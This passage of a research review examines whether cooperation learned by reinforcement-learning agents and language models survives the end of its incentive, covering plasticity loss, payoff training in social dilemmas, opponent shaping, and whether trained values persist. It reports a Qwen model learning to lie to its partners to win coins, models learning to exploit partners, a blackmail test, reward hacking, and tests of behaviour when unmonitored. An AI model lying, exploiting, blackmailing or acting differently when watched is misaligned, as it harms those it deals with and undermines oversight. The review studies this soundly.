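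The third change affects how a layer of units describes the agent's situation. If the units all rise and fall together, the description has few independent dimensions. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They recorded the units' outputs for many inputs, calculated the share p_k of each independent pattern (the singular values of the matrix of outputs, divided by their sum), and took

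effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

The effective rank is 4 when four patterns are equally strong, but only about 1.2 when one pattern has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each. In a cooperating agent, such a collapse could make a partner's defection look almost the same as cooperation, and the agent would then struggle to learn different responses to the two.

An agent can give up cooperation even when its network is severely damaged. Suppose every unit in the last hidden layer is dead. The output then depends only on the constant terms of the output layer, which training can still change. With two moves to choose from, the agent is in effect the one-parameter learner analysed earlier. It can still go from always cooperating to always defecting, but it can't learn to cooperate with some partners and exploit others. Loss of plasticity therefore more plausibly explains lasting cooperation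 in games where profitable defection takes skill, such as Clean Up, than in games where defecting is a single choice between two moves.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes cause the problem and which only accompany it. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse without a matching change in any of the three measures. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note that many proposed causes have counterexamples. They studied PPO agents that sample continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint, from a bell curve. As the curve narrows, the gradients grow without limit and the error surface becomes extremely steep in a few directions. Other researchers had linked such symptoms to loss of plasticity, but here they come from a nearly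 certain policy. The one-parameter agent also learned slowly when nearly certain, although its gradients vanished instead.

### Evidence from single agents

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues described how agents tend to overfit their earliest experiences. They let an agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. They also gave the stored experience of another overtrained, failing agent to a fresh copy of the same network. The fresh copy learned quickly, which showed that the data were good enough but the old network could not use them. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved from early overfitting to more measurable explanations, such as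 dead units and growing weights.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit as dormant if its average output is at most a small fraction of its layer's average. The number of dormant units rose throughout training, and dormant units usually stayed dormant. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a successful agent, its performance got worse, while a fresh network kept improving.

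One study traced much of the problem to changing targets. In an image-labelling task, the number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the labels were shuffled during training. Agents that learn together may be especially prone to this problem, because each agent's learning changes what the other's actions are worth, even if the payoffs stay the same.

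Dohare and colleagues also ran a version of the walking task in which the old behaviour stopped being the best one, much as it does when an incentive is removed. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. The robot largely kept its ability to adapt when they combined a penalty on large weights with "continual backpropagation", which replaces the least useful units with fresh ones, at a rate of about one per layer every 40 updates in this experiment.

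Experiments on this task usually last only about 3 million steps, and Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter less when an agent learns only a few tasks. It might therefore matter little after a single switch from rewarded to unrewarded cooperation. Short experiments may still be affected, though, because Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found the loss most pronounced early in training. In their most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

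### Evidence from teams of agents

There is less work on agents that learn together. *PRIME* (2026) notes that researchers have tried only a few of the known remedies in cooperative training. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) warns that such agents may overfit to early coordination patterns, which an observer could mistake for a commitment to cooperating.

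*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents work together to cook and deliver soup in a series of kitchens. To look for loss of plasticity, the researchers trained agents on ten kitchens in turn, for 100 million steps each, and repeated the series up to ten times.

| Passes through the ten kitchens | Loss of learning performance | Inactive units |
|---|---|---|
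| 1 | 0 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.166 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.201 | 51% |

Most of the drop in performance came by the third pass, before most of the increase in inactive units. Counting inactive units is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an agent can learn.

The loss was notably smaller than in earlier studies, including the one by Dohare and colleagues and *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which agents that cycled through Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. Tomilin and colleagues conjecture that it helped their agents to have a separate output layer, or "head", for each kitchen, which would keep the updates for one kitchen from interfering with those for another. Removing the separate heads reduced performance to about a third, but that was in an experiment on methods for preventing forgetting.

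In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a more serious loss in a much smaller game. Two agents each chose one of three actions and shared the payoff. They played five games in sequence, each with a different best pair of actions. The best pair earned 4 in the first game and 12 in each of the other four, where every other pair earned a negative payoff. When the agents returned to the first game, they had forgotten it and could not relearn it. Their estimates of its payoffs stayed much less accurate than when they had first learned it, even though this last phase was longer. Their gradients had fallen to almost zero and their weights had grown large.

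Liu and colleagues call a unit stagnant if its gradient, relative to the size of its weights, is less than a quarter of the average for its layer. They trained teams in a combat game that switched between two types of soldier every 500,000 steps. Between 0.5 and 3 million steps, the share of stagnant units in one part of the network rose from 13% to 45%. Repairing stagnant and overactive units raised the win rate from 82.5% to 91.2%, but applying the same procedure to units that were not stagnant gave a win rate of 77.5%. This supports the view that stagnant units cause some of the loss in performance.

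The stagnant units were mostly in the part of the network that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. Similarly, *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces slow learning from images mainly to the critic rather than the part that chooses actions. A cooperating agent's policy might therefore still be able to change, while its critic can't learn that defecting now brings more reward.

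Agents in both multi-agent studies share their rewards, so none can gain by exploiting a partner. The experiment closest to removing the incentive to cooperate is Liu and colleagues' hunting game, in which at least two agents must act together to catch an animal. A hare always gives a reward of 5, while a stag gives 10 in "summer" and −5 in "winter". Winter removes the incentive to hunt stags, but the agents can still benefit from cooperating to hunt hares.

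### Testing whether the agent can still learn

If an agent keeps cooperating after the incentive ends, loss of plasticity is a good explanation only if the agent also fails to learn things unrelated to cooperation. An experimenter can check this by trying to teach it an unrelated task.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used a procedure that would work well for testing whether cooperating agents can still learn. They trained language models on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, which left the original unaffected. A model with 5 million parameters began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently after the first cycle, and one with 83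 million did so only after the seventh. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but even the largest, with 314 million parameters, eventually began to lose it.

An experimenter could train copies of a cooperating agent on the neutral task at several points after removing the incentive. The experimenter would need to compare the results with those from a fresh network and from a copy saved when the agent had just learned to cooperate. The task should also use the agent's existing output layer, because a new one would add fresh parameters that could hide the network's reduced ability to learn.

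The neutral task should be about as hard as learning to defect. Suppose defecting will earn 1 point more than cooperating once the incentive ends. While the agent learns to cooperate, the experimenter can also give it 1 point for entering each game through the left door, until it does so as reliably as it cooperates. The experimenter then copies the agent and gives the copy the point for using the right door instead. A nearly deterministic policy should delay both changes by about the same amount. If the copy switches doors within 5,000 episodes but the original still cooperates after 50,000, general rigidity is a poor explanation for the continued cooperation. If both habits persist, there is no reason to think the agent values cooperation more than using the left door.

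The experimenter can also repair the network and continue training without the incentive. If rigidity was preserving cooperation, it should now decay. The possible results have different interpretations:

| Neutral task before repair | Cooperation after repair | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Decays | Rigidity was preserving cooperation |
| Fails | Persists | The repair failed, or something else also preserves cooperation |
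| Succeeds | Persists | Rigidity is not the reason |
| Succeeds | Decays | The repair disrupted cooperation, or the neutral task was too easy |

The experimenter should also repair some agents that still have an incentive to cooperate, to find out whether the repair itself disrupts cooperation. The experimenter should repeat the neutral task after the repair as well, because many remedies don't work. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested remedies on agents that, like PPO agents, learn only from their current policy's experience. Several remedies that had worked elsewhere failed, and some did worse than no treatment. A group of methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently.

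### Repairing the network without erasing a value

Restoring an agent's ability to learn might also erase a value it has learned. This is a serious problem for resets, which replace some or all of the network's weights with random ones. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of some agents' networks and the whole network of others. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, because the agents kept a buffer of past experience and could learn from it again.

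That buffer creates a new difficulty for a test of cooperation. It contains experiences from when cooperation paid, so an agent that relearns from it may return to cooperating simply because the records are out of date. Emptying the buffer doesn't solve the problem, because a full reset without a buffer makes the agent forget everything, as Dohare and colleagues point out. If the agent then learns to defect, its defection is no evidence of what the original agent valued.

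A better option is plasticity injection, which Nikishin, Oh and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023). They freeze the last layers of the network, called the head, and add two identical copies of a new, random head. One copy can learn and the other stays frozen. The output becomes

old head + trainable new head − frozen copy of the new head

At first the two new heads cancel each other out, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Any later change in its behavior must come from further training. The repair by Liu and colleagues applies the same idea to individual units.

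Nikishin and colleagues used injection to diagnose agents that had stopped improving at Atari games. It doubled the final score in *Phoenix*, which suggests that the network had lost plasticity. In *Assault*, injection made no difference because the problem was a lack of exploration. The agent had reached a point where it needed an action that had not mattered before. A cooperating agent that almost never tries defecting has a similar problem. Injection doesn't change its action probabilities, so it may keep cooperating for a long time even if its network has fully regained the ability to learn. Continued cooperation after injection is therefore not enough to show that the agent values cooperation.

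Injection does not fully answer the objection either. It preserves the agent's behaviour at the moment of repair, but it adds fresh parameters that can learn to override the old head. If a value had made the old head resistant to change, injection would bypass that resistance. The experimenter can check for this by applying injection to agents that still learn the neutral task well. If their cooperation decays faster than that of similar agents without injection, the procedure weakens cooperation, and decay after injection is not good evidence of earlier rigidity.

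No published study appears to have run either test on agents that learned to cooperate and then lost the incentive, but other evidence is available for some of the earlier experiments. Loss of plasticity in a network can't explain the slow decline in Baumann and colleagues' game of Chicken, because those agents had one parameter each and no hidden units. The selfish agents in Willis and colleagues' orchard became restrained again when reward sharing increased, so they could evidently still learn. Before ending the incentive for Hao and colleagues' blocked agents, an experimenter could test copies of them on a neutral task to see whether they could still learn something else.

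## Language models trained further for their own payoff

The small agents in the earlier experiments learned to cooperate because a game rewarded it. Language models often cooperate before anyone has trained them on a game. They first learn to predict human text (pretraining), and then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. These stages don't normally reward a model for cooperating in a game, although raters may prefer answers that sound cooperative. So when a language model is trained on its own payoff in a social dilemma, its existing tendency to cooperate usually starts to lower its reward, rather than losing a reward it used to earn.

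The strength of that tendency varies a lot between models. In *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on model behaviour, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round of ten matches each, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated only 71% of the time. ("7B" means the model has 7 billion parameters.)

It is also unclear which stage of training makes language models cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages in each of seven families of open models. In one of its games, each of three players can pay a cost to benefit the other two. Models with only pretraining cooperated in about 54% of rounds when they could see up to forty past rounds. The rate was 13% to 16% after training on example answers, and 9% to 12% after further training on preferences or rewards. The pretrained models' rate barely changed when the benefits shrank from 2.4 times the cost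 to 1.1 times, so some of their cooperation may have been close to random choice.

The prompt also affects how much a model cooperates. Averaged over six games, showing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 8 to 11 percentage points in the later-stage models and by about 1 point in the pretrained ones. To show that training eroded a model's cooperation, researchers therefore need to measure it before and after training with the same game and prompt.

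### Training against a copy of itself

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained four open models, using each model's own payoff as the reward: Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model played ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its total points, and labelled the moves A and B so that the model could not just rely on descriptions of the game in its training data.

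The learning algorithm is a version of GRPO for games with several rounds and players. It scores each move by the points the player earned from then on, with each later round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. It then compares that score with the average in the group's other games. Unlike standard GRPO, it does not divide the difference by the spread of rewards, so a larger temptation should speed up learning.

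All four models started with an average reward above 1 point per round, which is the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down to that level. One run took about six hours on a single H100 graphics processor. In a related test with Qwen 2.5 7B, all three runs ended at an average of 1.0.

Little in this set-up would have slowed the decline. The settings for the Prisoner's Dilemma included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rare defections were also likely to appear in the data. A batch of 128 ten-round games contains 1,280 moves by each player, so even a model that defected on 0.1% of its moves would defect at least once in 72% of batches.

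The result does not mean that cooperation could not have paid. A weight of 0.9 on the next round is well above the 0.5 that permanent retaliation requires with these payoffs. What defection earns depends on how the partner responds, as these discounted totals over ten rounds show:

| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever happens | 19.5 | 32.6 |
| Answers defection with defection | 19.5 | 10.5 |

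The training method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the model starts out cooperating without reliably punishing defection, the updates make it more likely to defect. The partner is a copy of the same model, so it changes in the same way, and soon a player who cooperates usually faces a partner who defects, and earns nothing. The fixed length of the games is an unlikely cause, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random.

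### Two bargaining games

Piche and colleagues also used two games about dividing items. In Split No-Comm, the players claim shares of hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a given player, and both can see all the values. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before claiming. In both games, if the claims add up to more than the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to their claims.

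Suppose the player with the winning hand claims all ten coins. If the other player claims none, the winner earns 100 points and the other earns 0. If the other player also claims all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other. The second claim therefore earns the player who makes it 5 points and reduces the partner's score by 50. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so two players who always leave the coins to the winner average 50 points each per round, while two who always claim all ten average 27.5.

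All the models ended up greedy in both games. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing. Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and became greedy without first cooperating, so their results show a failure to learn cooperation rather than its decay.

The settings for these games included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight was only 0.001. The program divided rewards by 100, so the 5-point temptation became 0.05, or 50 times the penalty's weight. By the earlier formula for two actions, a temptation that large relative to the penalty's weight would reduce cooperation from 99.9% to practically zero.

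In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models still sent each other honest messages about which hand they held, then claimed every coin. Honest messages did not lower their payoffs, since a partner that always claims everything does so regardless of the message.

### Small adapters are enough

Piche and colleagues trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. For a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, an adapter of the size they used (rank 32) adds 256,000 trainable numbers to 16 million frozen ones. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so payoff training in these experiments overrode the model's cooperation without changing the weights that had produced it.

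Much smaller adapters can have the same effect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using rank-2 adapters and 200 to 300 rounds of updates. Both learned to defect, and each earned an average of 1 point per round. A small change to a model can therefore be enough to reverse its cooperation, though these experiments do not establish how training all of its weights would affect that cooperation.

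### What the partner does

In other experiments, Piche and colleagues froze the partner and trained only the other player, again on its own payoff. The results differed sharply between partners.

When Qwen 2.5 7B played Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps, averaged over three runs. Against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, this took about 150 steps in a single run. In both cases Qwen's reward kept rising while its partner's fell.

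The learner won coins partly by lying. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the partner accepted this. The models that trained against themselves had stayed honest, but here lying could earn the learner more coins. Both frozen partners ran with low reasoning effort, and much stronger models now exist, so the same lie might fail against a current model.

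The outcome was the opposite when the frozen partner was a reciprocator, an agent trained to cooperate with cooperators and punish greed. A new learner, trained with the same method as before, could not gain by exploiting this partner and learned to cooperate instead, on average over eight runs. Training on payoff therefore teaches whatever works against the current partner, whether that is defection or cooperation.

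A learner can benefit from reciprocity only if its updates take later rounds into account. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B on its own payoff against tit-for-tat, and the model learned to defect. With their payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting if later rounds are given enough weight.

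The likely reason is the training software. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to write their own version because the standard one treats each answer as a separate episode. If Tennant and colleagues used the standard version, the model got credit only for the current round, in which defecting always earns 1 point more.

| Study | Trained model | Partner | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Four models, 4B to 8B | A copy of itself, also learning | Defection |
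| Piche and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Frozen GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5 nano | Exploitation |
| Piche and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Frozen reciprocator | Cooperation |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A second learner | Defection |
| Tennant and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Tit-for-tat | Defection |

### How Advantage Alignment trains a reciprocator

Piche and colleagues produced their reciprocators with a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect its partner's.

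The method assumes that the more an action earns the partner, the more often the partner will choose it. The agent's later moves affect how much the partner's earlier moves earn. The agent should therefore leave the partner better off after a move that helped the agent, so that the partner repeats it, and worse off after a harmful one.

An ordinary policy gradient method weights each move by its advantage, which is how much better the agent did than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

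weight of a move = A + βγ · (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) · A′

Here A is the agent's own advantage from the current move, A′ is the partner's advantage at the same point, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. When recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the term favours moves that help the partner and discourages moves that hurt it. When recent rounds have gone badly, it does the reverse.

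Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. As an example with these values, suppose that cooperating now would lose the agent 1 point of advantage and give its partner 3. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, because its partner cooperated, the move gets a weight of −1 + 0.45 × 1.8 × 3 = 1.43, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, because the partner defected, the weight is −3.43 and cooperation becomes less likely.

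With small neural networks, Duque and colleagues found that this rule leads to behaviour close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also proved that the extra term vanishes when both agents are already at an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so we should not expect the method to move two agents out of it. Starting with language models that tend to cooperate could therefore help the method succeed.

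Trained this way, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 points per round against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation earns 3. Without the extra term, it averaged 1.0. The method was less reliable in the bargaining games, where two of eight runs ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues trace the bad runs to a growing mismatch between the program that generated the model's answers and the one that trained it, which spoiled the updates. Olmo 3 7B did worse. All three of its runs broke down on Trust-and-Split after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed answers, another case of cooperation failing for reasons that have little to do with incentives.

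The trained reciprocators do not appear to value cooperation for its own sake. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points per round against a partner that always shared fairly and would not punish them for taking more, while that partner earned 103. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did keep cooperating with a partner that never retaliates, even though defecting would have earned them 5 points instead of 3. But they were no longer learning, so the test could not show whether further training against such a partner would have led them to defect.

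Piche and colleagues also did not go on to train the reciprocators on their own payoff alone, which would be the closest equivalent of switching off the planner. There is some reason to expect cooperation to decay under such training. When two reciprocators always cooperate, neither has to punish the other, so training does little to maintain their tendency to punish. If that tendency fades through drift or unrelated updates, defecting again earns more than cooperating.

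Rewarding each agent for the group's total can also produce cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 of a possible 50 points with one another. Against agents trained on their own payoff, they earned 17.5 points while their partners earned 50.6. The reciprocators did better against the same kind of partner, earning 26.2 points while their partners earned 30.0.

Cooperation learned from a shared reward may not carry over consistently to other games, either. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120B model to work in teams whose agents all shared one reward. In separate tests of collective action, the model did not become uniformly more cooperative. How much it cooperated varied with the incentives in each situation and with enforcement.

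### Selfishness outside the training game

A model that has learned to defect in one game may have learned only something about that game. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether the change goes further. They trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three tests on which it had not trained:

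- the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another who has no say
- Social Value Orientation, which uses choices between ways of dividing resources to measure how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome
- a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry

The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. The original model was more generous in the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't retaliate, so that extra generosity can't have been a strategy for securing future cooperation.

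One explanation is that the original model had a general disposition to consider others, which supported its behaviour in all these tests, and that payoff training weakened it. If so, the model had something like a value, but an unstable one. Another is that the training added a new habit, such as picking whichever option gives the model the most points. That habit would lower the scores in the same way even if the earlier generosity had come from many separate habits.

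Before-and-after scores can't separate these explanations, but an experiment with a reciprocator might. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on their own payoff, one against an unconditional cooperator and the other against a reciprocator. The first should learn to defect and the second to cooperate, because those choices earn them more points. If both copies then gave less in the Dictator Game, the likely cause would be a new habit of maximising points. If only the first gave less, the more likely cause would be its practice at defecting.

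Other evidence on how far the effects of such training spread is mixed. Singh (2026) found in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* that payoff-only training in the same kind of game left Gemma 2 27B's scores on two ethics tests almost unchanged, while Gemma 2 9B got worse on one of them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks without becoming more broadly misaligned. OpenAI, however, reports that reinforcement learning on scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the training domains. Whether selfishness spreads may depend on the model and on how closely the tests resemble the training.

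### Retraining a selfish model

Tennant and colleagues also changed the reward partway through training, but they started with the selfish one. They trained Gemma 2 2B on game payoffs for 500 episodes, then on one of two moral rewards for another 500, using adapters with about 5% as many parameters as the model. The "deontological" reward subtracts 3 points whenever the model defects against a partner that has just cooperated. The "utilitarian" reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.

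The selfish models became more cooperative under either reward. By the end of training they cooperated less than models that had received only moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes, but in later tests the two groups behaved similarly. Restoring cooperation may have been easier than teaching it from nothing, because the original weights were still in place beneath the adapter.

The models also applied what they had learned to four other games, in which the moves had new names. Those trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected after a defection. Those trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time, even in a game where cooperating lowered the total payoff, which the reward was meant to teach them to maximise. They carried over the habit of cooperating to the new games rather than the goal of maximising the total.

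Some of the transfer may have been even more superficial. In training, "action1" meant cooperate and "action2" meant defect, and when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings in a test, the models did not adjust properly. The new names, "action3" and "action4", kept the cooperative move first, so a model that had only learned to prefer the lower number would also have appeared to generalise. That preference can't explain the choices of the deontological models, which depended on what the partner had just done. But the possibility is a reason to shuffle the labels before concluding that a model has learned to value cooperation.

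No published study appears to have reversed the two phases, training on moral rewards first and game payoffs second. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows that small sets of example answers can give GPT-4o either a self-interested or a moral style of play, but each version starts from the original model. Tennant and colleagues' set-up would need little change to run this experiment. Since their payoff-only training led to defection even against tit-for-tat, the second phase would penalize the learned cooperation. The comparison would be the original model trained on payoffs alone.

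## Whether trained values survive later training on other things

Training a language model on its own payoff penalises it for cooperating whenever defecting earns more. Most of a model's training instead teaches it to write code, solve mathematics problems or follow instructions, and neither rewards nor penalises cooperation. Most of the evidence on the effects of this neglect concerns compassion, honesty or general good conduct, so it applies to cooperation only by analogy.

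Neglect can still disturb cooperation through shared parameters. Let C measure how cooperative a model is, and let L be the loss that the later training reduces. One small step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes C by about

ΔC ≈ −η · (∇C · ∇L)

The product ∇C · ∇L measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is zero, the step leaves cooperation unchanged. If it is positive, the step that reduces the loss also reduces cooperation. If it is negative, cooperation rises as a side effect. A penalty on cooperation makes the product positive. Under neglect, its sign depends on how the network happens to store the two abilities, and no later update is aimed at repairing any damage to cooperation.

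### Compassion after training on helpfulness or code

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. They then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or coding. Some copies learned to imitate 5,000 example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Others were trained with GRPO on 1,500 prompts, with a separate model scoring their answers.

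The compassion test consists of questions about situations that affect animals, and another language model grades the answers. These are the scores on its 30 English questions:

| Later training | Score | Relative to no later training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 100% |
| Coding, supervised | 65.2% | 108% |
| Helpfulness, supervised | 35.7% | 59% |
| Coding, GRPO | 30.3% | 50% |
| Helpfulness, GRPO | 15.4% | 26% |

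Training on coding did less damage to compassion than training on helpfulness under both methods. It left compassion intact under supervised fine-tuning, where the small gain is within the noise, but halved the score under GRPO.

The experiment had no model trained without the compassion texts, so the last column does not show what share of the taught compassion survived. If such a model would have scored 30%, mid-training added about 30 points, and fewer than 6 of them remained after supervised helpfulness training.

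Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference between the two subjects to overlapping internal representations. Helpfulness data include requests for advice and opinions, and answering these may use the same representations as moral judgement, while coding may use largely separate ones. The researchers did not measure the overlap, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The subject of the later training could also matter by affecting whether a model raises ethics unasked, which partly determines its score. In one test question, a landowner who is considering culling several hundred wild horses asks about the options. The model trained on helpfulness described permits and costs, and scored 0%. The model trained on coding also suggested culling, but it mentioned ethical concerns, fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100%. Example answers that stick to practical matters teach a model not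 to raise ethics unasked, and the scoring model used in GRPO may have marked down unrequested moral comments. Helpfulness training may therefore have penalised the measured behaviour, while coding training came closer to neither rewarding nor penalising it.

Some of the loss may also reflect a general decline in ability. After supervised helpfulness training, the model's score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, and 2 of 20 sampled answers were partly incoherent. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, the experiment can't show whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful. The GRPO runs also used different scoring models for the two subjects.

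The decline in compassion also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English. On 84 non-English questions, the model scored 38.6% before the later training, 22.9% after supervised helpfulness training and 48.6% after supervised coding training. A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave less consistent results. On its 67 English questions, the coding-trained model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness-trained model in one evaluation and only 2.8 points higher in another.

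### What "persistent" means in OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports that training on beneficial traits also improves behaviour in other domains. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They describe the resulting behaviour as persistent because it held up better under hostile prompts and further training on harmful examples. The main experiments do not test whether the traits survive further training that is neutral rather than harmful.

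The hostile prompts told the model to play a character who gives bad medical guidance. Across five health evaluations, the trait-trained model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The average score of a comparison model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

In the other test, the researchers trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell:

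| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The last three rows are closer to neglect, since the harmful examples concerned only medical advice. On those evaluations, the trait-trained model lost an average of 0.10 and the comparison model lost 0.36. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make some good behaviour harder to train away, whether or not it rewards these traits.

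The model also learned the traits alongside its ordinary training, which made up the other 95% of the data. To test neglect directly, the researchers could have removed the 5% that taught the traits and continued training on the rest.

### Constitutional mid-training

A study led by Desiree Cho did include neutral later training. It tested whether principles work better if they are introduced before fine-tuning, according to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. The researchers mid-trained versions of a 120B model on texts based on Anthropic's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. A control model received no such texts. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on school mathematics problems.

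In one test, the models had an opportunity to blackmail someone. The constitutional models' blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than the control's after mid-training, 18.7 points lower after fine-tuning and 17.5 points lower after training on mathematics. Fine-tuning made all the models blackmail more, so without a control, the increase would have looked like the constitutional training wearing off.

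Right after mid-training, the constitutional models also did better on tests where a user pressured them over two turns, two values conflicted, or the prompt varied whether anyone was monitoring them. After supervised fine-tuning, they no longer had a significant advantage on any of these tests.

This is consistent with OpenAI's results. OpenAI tested its model with hostile prompts just after the model had learned the beneficial traits, and the constitutional models also resisted pressure better at that point. They lost their advantage only after further training on other things, which OpenAI did not do before its test. A social dilemma sets an agent's own payoff against its partner's, so the tests with pressure or conflict may predict cooperation better than the blackmail result does.

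OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model mid-trained on texts about aligned AI chose aligned actions more often than a baseline did, but by smaller margins than in an earlier study.

### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance, so the word refers only to what the model expresses.

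Supervised fine-tuning changed these values quickly. Training a 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised its share of neutral answers by only 1 point but its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach views on immigration.

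The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. With standard datasets, this stage usually changed values much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair often took the same stance and differed only in style or tone.

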